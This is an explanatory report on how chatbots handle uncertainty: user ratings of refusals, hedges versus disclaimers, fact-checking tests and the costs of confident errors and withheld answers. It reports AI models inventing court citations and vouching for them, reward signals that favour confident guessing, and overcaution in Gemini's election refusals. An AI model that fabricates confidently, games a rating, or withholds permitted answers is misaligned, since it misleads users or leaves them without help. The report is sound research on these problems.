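Participants had some idea which answers were wrong. On another five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers at about 3.9 and of wrong ones at about 3.1. The lower rating is still just above the midpoint, so the wrong answers did not seem clearly false to them. They also thought the AI was only about 10 percentage points less confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

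These ratings can be converted to a test scale, where a right answer scores 1 and an abstention 0. A wrong answer then scores about 0.7 compared with a bare refusal, and 0.58 compared with the best-liked kind of refusal, which was rare and came with a reason. Ordinary accuracy scoring gives a wrong answer 0. A model trained purely on such ratings would therefore score better by answering even when it was certain to be wrong, which is a stronger incentive to guess than any leaderboard provides. Nahar and colleagues raise the same worry about reinforcement learning from human feedback. This incentive would add to reward models' existing tendency to favour confident wording.

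The participants had no personal use for the answers, however, and nobody told them afterwards which ones were false. Someone who had acted on a wrong answer and been harmed by it would presumably rate it lower. But a company that asks for a rating as soon as the reply appears gets it before the user has acted on the answer.

### Giving a reason

When two of 18 replies were refusals, giving a reason raised people's satisfaction with the refusals by 0.68 points. When four were refusals, the gain was 0.18 points, which was not statistically significant. It made no difference which of the two reasons people saw.

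The researchers conclude that explanations can't make up for frequent refusals. Repetition may be part of the cause, because participants who saw four refusals read each reason twice, in the same words, while those who saw two read each reason once. A system that explained what was missing from each question might keep the benefit of explanations for longer.

Rare refusals slightly lowered satisfaction even when they came with a reason. Average satisfaction over all 18 replies was 3.21 in the group that saw these refusals and 3.38 in the group that saw none, a difference that was only just significant. The two refusals account for nearly all of the difference, because people rated the other answers about the same in both groups.

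The experiment did not test whether it helps to suggest a next step, such as contacting an office that would know the answer. Nahar and colleagues cite earlier work by Wester and colleagues, in which curt refusals frustrated people more than refusals that gave information or pointed them elsewhere. Suggesting a next step may therefore help, but it is unknown how much it adds to simply giving a reason.

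Participants also rated the system as a whole on 13 items, including whether it seemed competent, trustworthy and useful. These ratings hardly differed between the five groups. A developer who surveyed users only about the product in general might therefore miss the large effect of refusals on ratings of single replies.

The exception was people with a high *need for cognitive closure*, who want definite answers and dislike ambiguity. They rated the system that never refused 0.41 points above the ones that did. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones: their accuracy ratings for the two differed by 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with a low need for closure. Making a model answer more often to please these users would expose them to more errors, which they are less likely to notice.

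### Do refusals make the other answers more credible?

Participants rated the AI's answers as equally accurate, and the AI as equally confident, whether or not it had refused other questions, although people might reasonably trust an adviser's answers more if the adviser sometimes admits ignorance. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that users do not automatically see caution as a sign of discernment.

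In this experiment, though, the refusals did not show discernment, because they replaced right and wrong answers equally. The group without refusals saw nine right answers and nine wrong ones, the groups with two refusals saw eight of each, and the groups with four saw seven of each. Half of the answers given were right in every group, so it would have been a mistake to trust the refusing systems more.

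A fairer test would use a system that mostly declines when it would be wrong. If the system had withheld 4 of its 9 wrong answers, 9 of the remaining 14 (64%) would have been right. Participants would also need to find out which answers were correct, or they couldn't learn that the system's refusals were well chosen.

### What "probably" tells a reader

A hedge gives the user an answer and a warning together, but words such as "probably" mean different things to different people. Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, gave the classic account of this problem in 1964. A 1951 intelligence report had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility", by which Kent meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their figures ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent proposed fixing the meaning of such words, with "probable" standing for about 75%.

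No such agreement exists for chat models. Suppose a model is 60% sure that Dorothy Hodgkin won the Nobel Prize in 1964 and writes "Probably 1964". A reader who takes "probably" to mean 90% will be overconfident, even though the word fairly described the model's confidence. A percentage would be clearer, but it would help only if it were reliable, and Kumaran's tests suggest that it often isn't.

Hedges can make people rely less on a language model. In a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Nahar and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had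 a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

The rise in accuracy implies that people avoided more wrong answers than they lost right ones. They may still have lost some right ones, since a doubtful tone is a reason to reject a right answer too. The net effect depends on which answers the model hedges.

In an experiment published in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Hedges that reflect the chance of error can therefore improve users' judgement as well as lower their trust.

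### Hedges and blanket disclaimers

The consumer group Which? found that most AI search tools warn users about possible mistakes. In its test, experts gave the tools accuracy scores of between 58% and 67%, so the warning was justified. According to Which?, ChatGPT stated that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Europe's Schengen countries, which is untrue for UK residents, who don't need a visa. Because the warning was the same for every answer, it gave users no reason to doubt that claim more than any other.

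A useful hedge marks the claim in doubt and appears more often where errors are more likely. The table shows how much such hedges help in an invented set of 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, if the reader checks every answer with a warning.

| Warning | Answers to check | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Disclaimer on every answer | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Hedges on 25 answers at random | 25 | 5 | 15 |
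| Hedges on 25 answers, 15 of them wrong | 25 | 15 | 5 |

With the disclaimer, readers find every error only if they check every answer, and then the chatbot has saved them little work. Most people will presumably stop noticing the disclaimer, which puts them in the first row of the table. Random hedges are no more useful than choosing which answers to check at random. Well-placed hedges let readers find three quarters of the errors by doing a quarter of the checking.

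Real hedges seem to fall well short of this, since most of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* had none.

A hedge is also more useful when it is attached to the specific claim in doubt. The consumer group Which? found that Meta AI got the timings and amounts wrong when asked about compensation for delayed flights. A reply that plainly described the right to claim but marked the amount as uncertain would show the passenger what to look up. A general warning at the end, such as "I may be wrong about some of this", would cast equal doubt on the correct parts.

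### Asking the same question every day

For its 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked widely used chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 of the questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They judged factual accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* says there were five models. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, which appears to cover the same report, lists them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

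Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some models presented outdated information as current, and some described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases, a model's answers were clearly inconsistent over time.

A person who asks only once, on the Sunday, gets the wrong answer and can't know that the model would have answered differently a day later. Asking the same question every day reveals this variation, which is a sign of doubt. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tested uses such variation to decide when to abstain, but it would not catch an out-of-date benefit rate that the model repeats every day.

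The errors about the UK's nations need a different remedy. If a rule holds only in England, adding "in England" corrects the claim, whereas "I may be wrong" only weakens it.

Full Fact (2026) had also tested chatbots in August on fake images and false claims circulating online. Several models repeated misinformation before and after the charity published its fact checks, although some later corrected their errors. OpenAI objected that the charity had tested its models through the developer interface, which does not behave exactly like the consumer version of ChatGPT.

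Full Fact's findings describe how the answers went wrong more than how sure they sounded. An older test compares the two directly. In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked where the excerpts came from. DW reports that the tools failed in 60% of cases, with failure rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. At least 119 of its errors therefore came without a warning.

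Current chatbots have improved since then, at least on some subjects. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did so better than search engines. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Forum AI found much weaker performance when it asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also gives a failure rate of 90% on elections, but that figure includes bias and the choice of sources as well as factual errors, so it is a poor measure of confident errors.

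### The cost of a confident error

Courts have documented the harm from fabricated references especially well. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers for an injured airline passenger cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, largely because they stood by the decisions after the court had questioned them. The judge also ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions. The dispute also shows how a confident reply can discourage a check that would take a lawyer only minutes.

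Fewer studies measure how often people act on such errors. Nahar and colleagues describe one in which an AI persona made up answers to 52% of the questions it had no information to answer. People accepted the made-up answer more than half the time. According to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*, people follow wrong advice from automated systems because they either overlook signs of error or think the system's judgement is better than their own.

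Most other tests count errors that could do harm. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about voting in the 2026 US elections and found that 12% of answers could mislead people in a way that affected their ability to vote. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November, a day late. The share of accurate and complete answers ranged from 61% for Muse Spark to 89% for GPT-5.5. BMJ (2026) describes a study that asked five chatbots health questions in February 2025, on subjects where misinformation was already common. A fifth of the answers were "highly problematic", according to *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026). These figures don't measure how many people missed a vote or took the wrong treatment.

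### The cost of a withheld answer

There is less evidence about harm from excessive caution than about harm from confident errors. A false citation stays in a court file, where an opposing lawyer can find it. But if a chatbot declines to say whether a tenant can challenge an eviction, and the tenant gives up, no document records the loss, and the tenant may not know that the model could have answered.

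Benchmarks measure part of this loss. For example, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 got more SimpleQA questions right when they were told to guess. But a missing trivia answer harms nobody, and such tests don't measure how often people need the answers that chatbots withhold in ordinary use.

The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* (2024) found that Google's Gemini often declined questions about that year's UK general election that ChatGPT and Perplexity generally answered. The reason was probably a policy on a sensitive subject more than a lack of knowledge, but voters got no answer either way. Whether they found the information elsewhere is unknown. A count of refusals would miss incomplete answers. In ISD's test, a further 16% of answers were accurate but left out something useful to a voter, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity.

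The satisfaction ratings in Nahar and colleagues' experiment measure annoyance, so they do not fill this gap. An annoying refusal can be harmless if the user finds the answer in a minute, and a polite one can be harmful if the user gives up. To measure the harm, researchers would have to follow people after a refusal and record whether they found a correct answer, how long it took and what they did if they failed.
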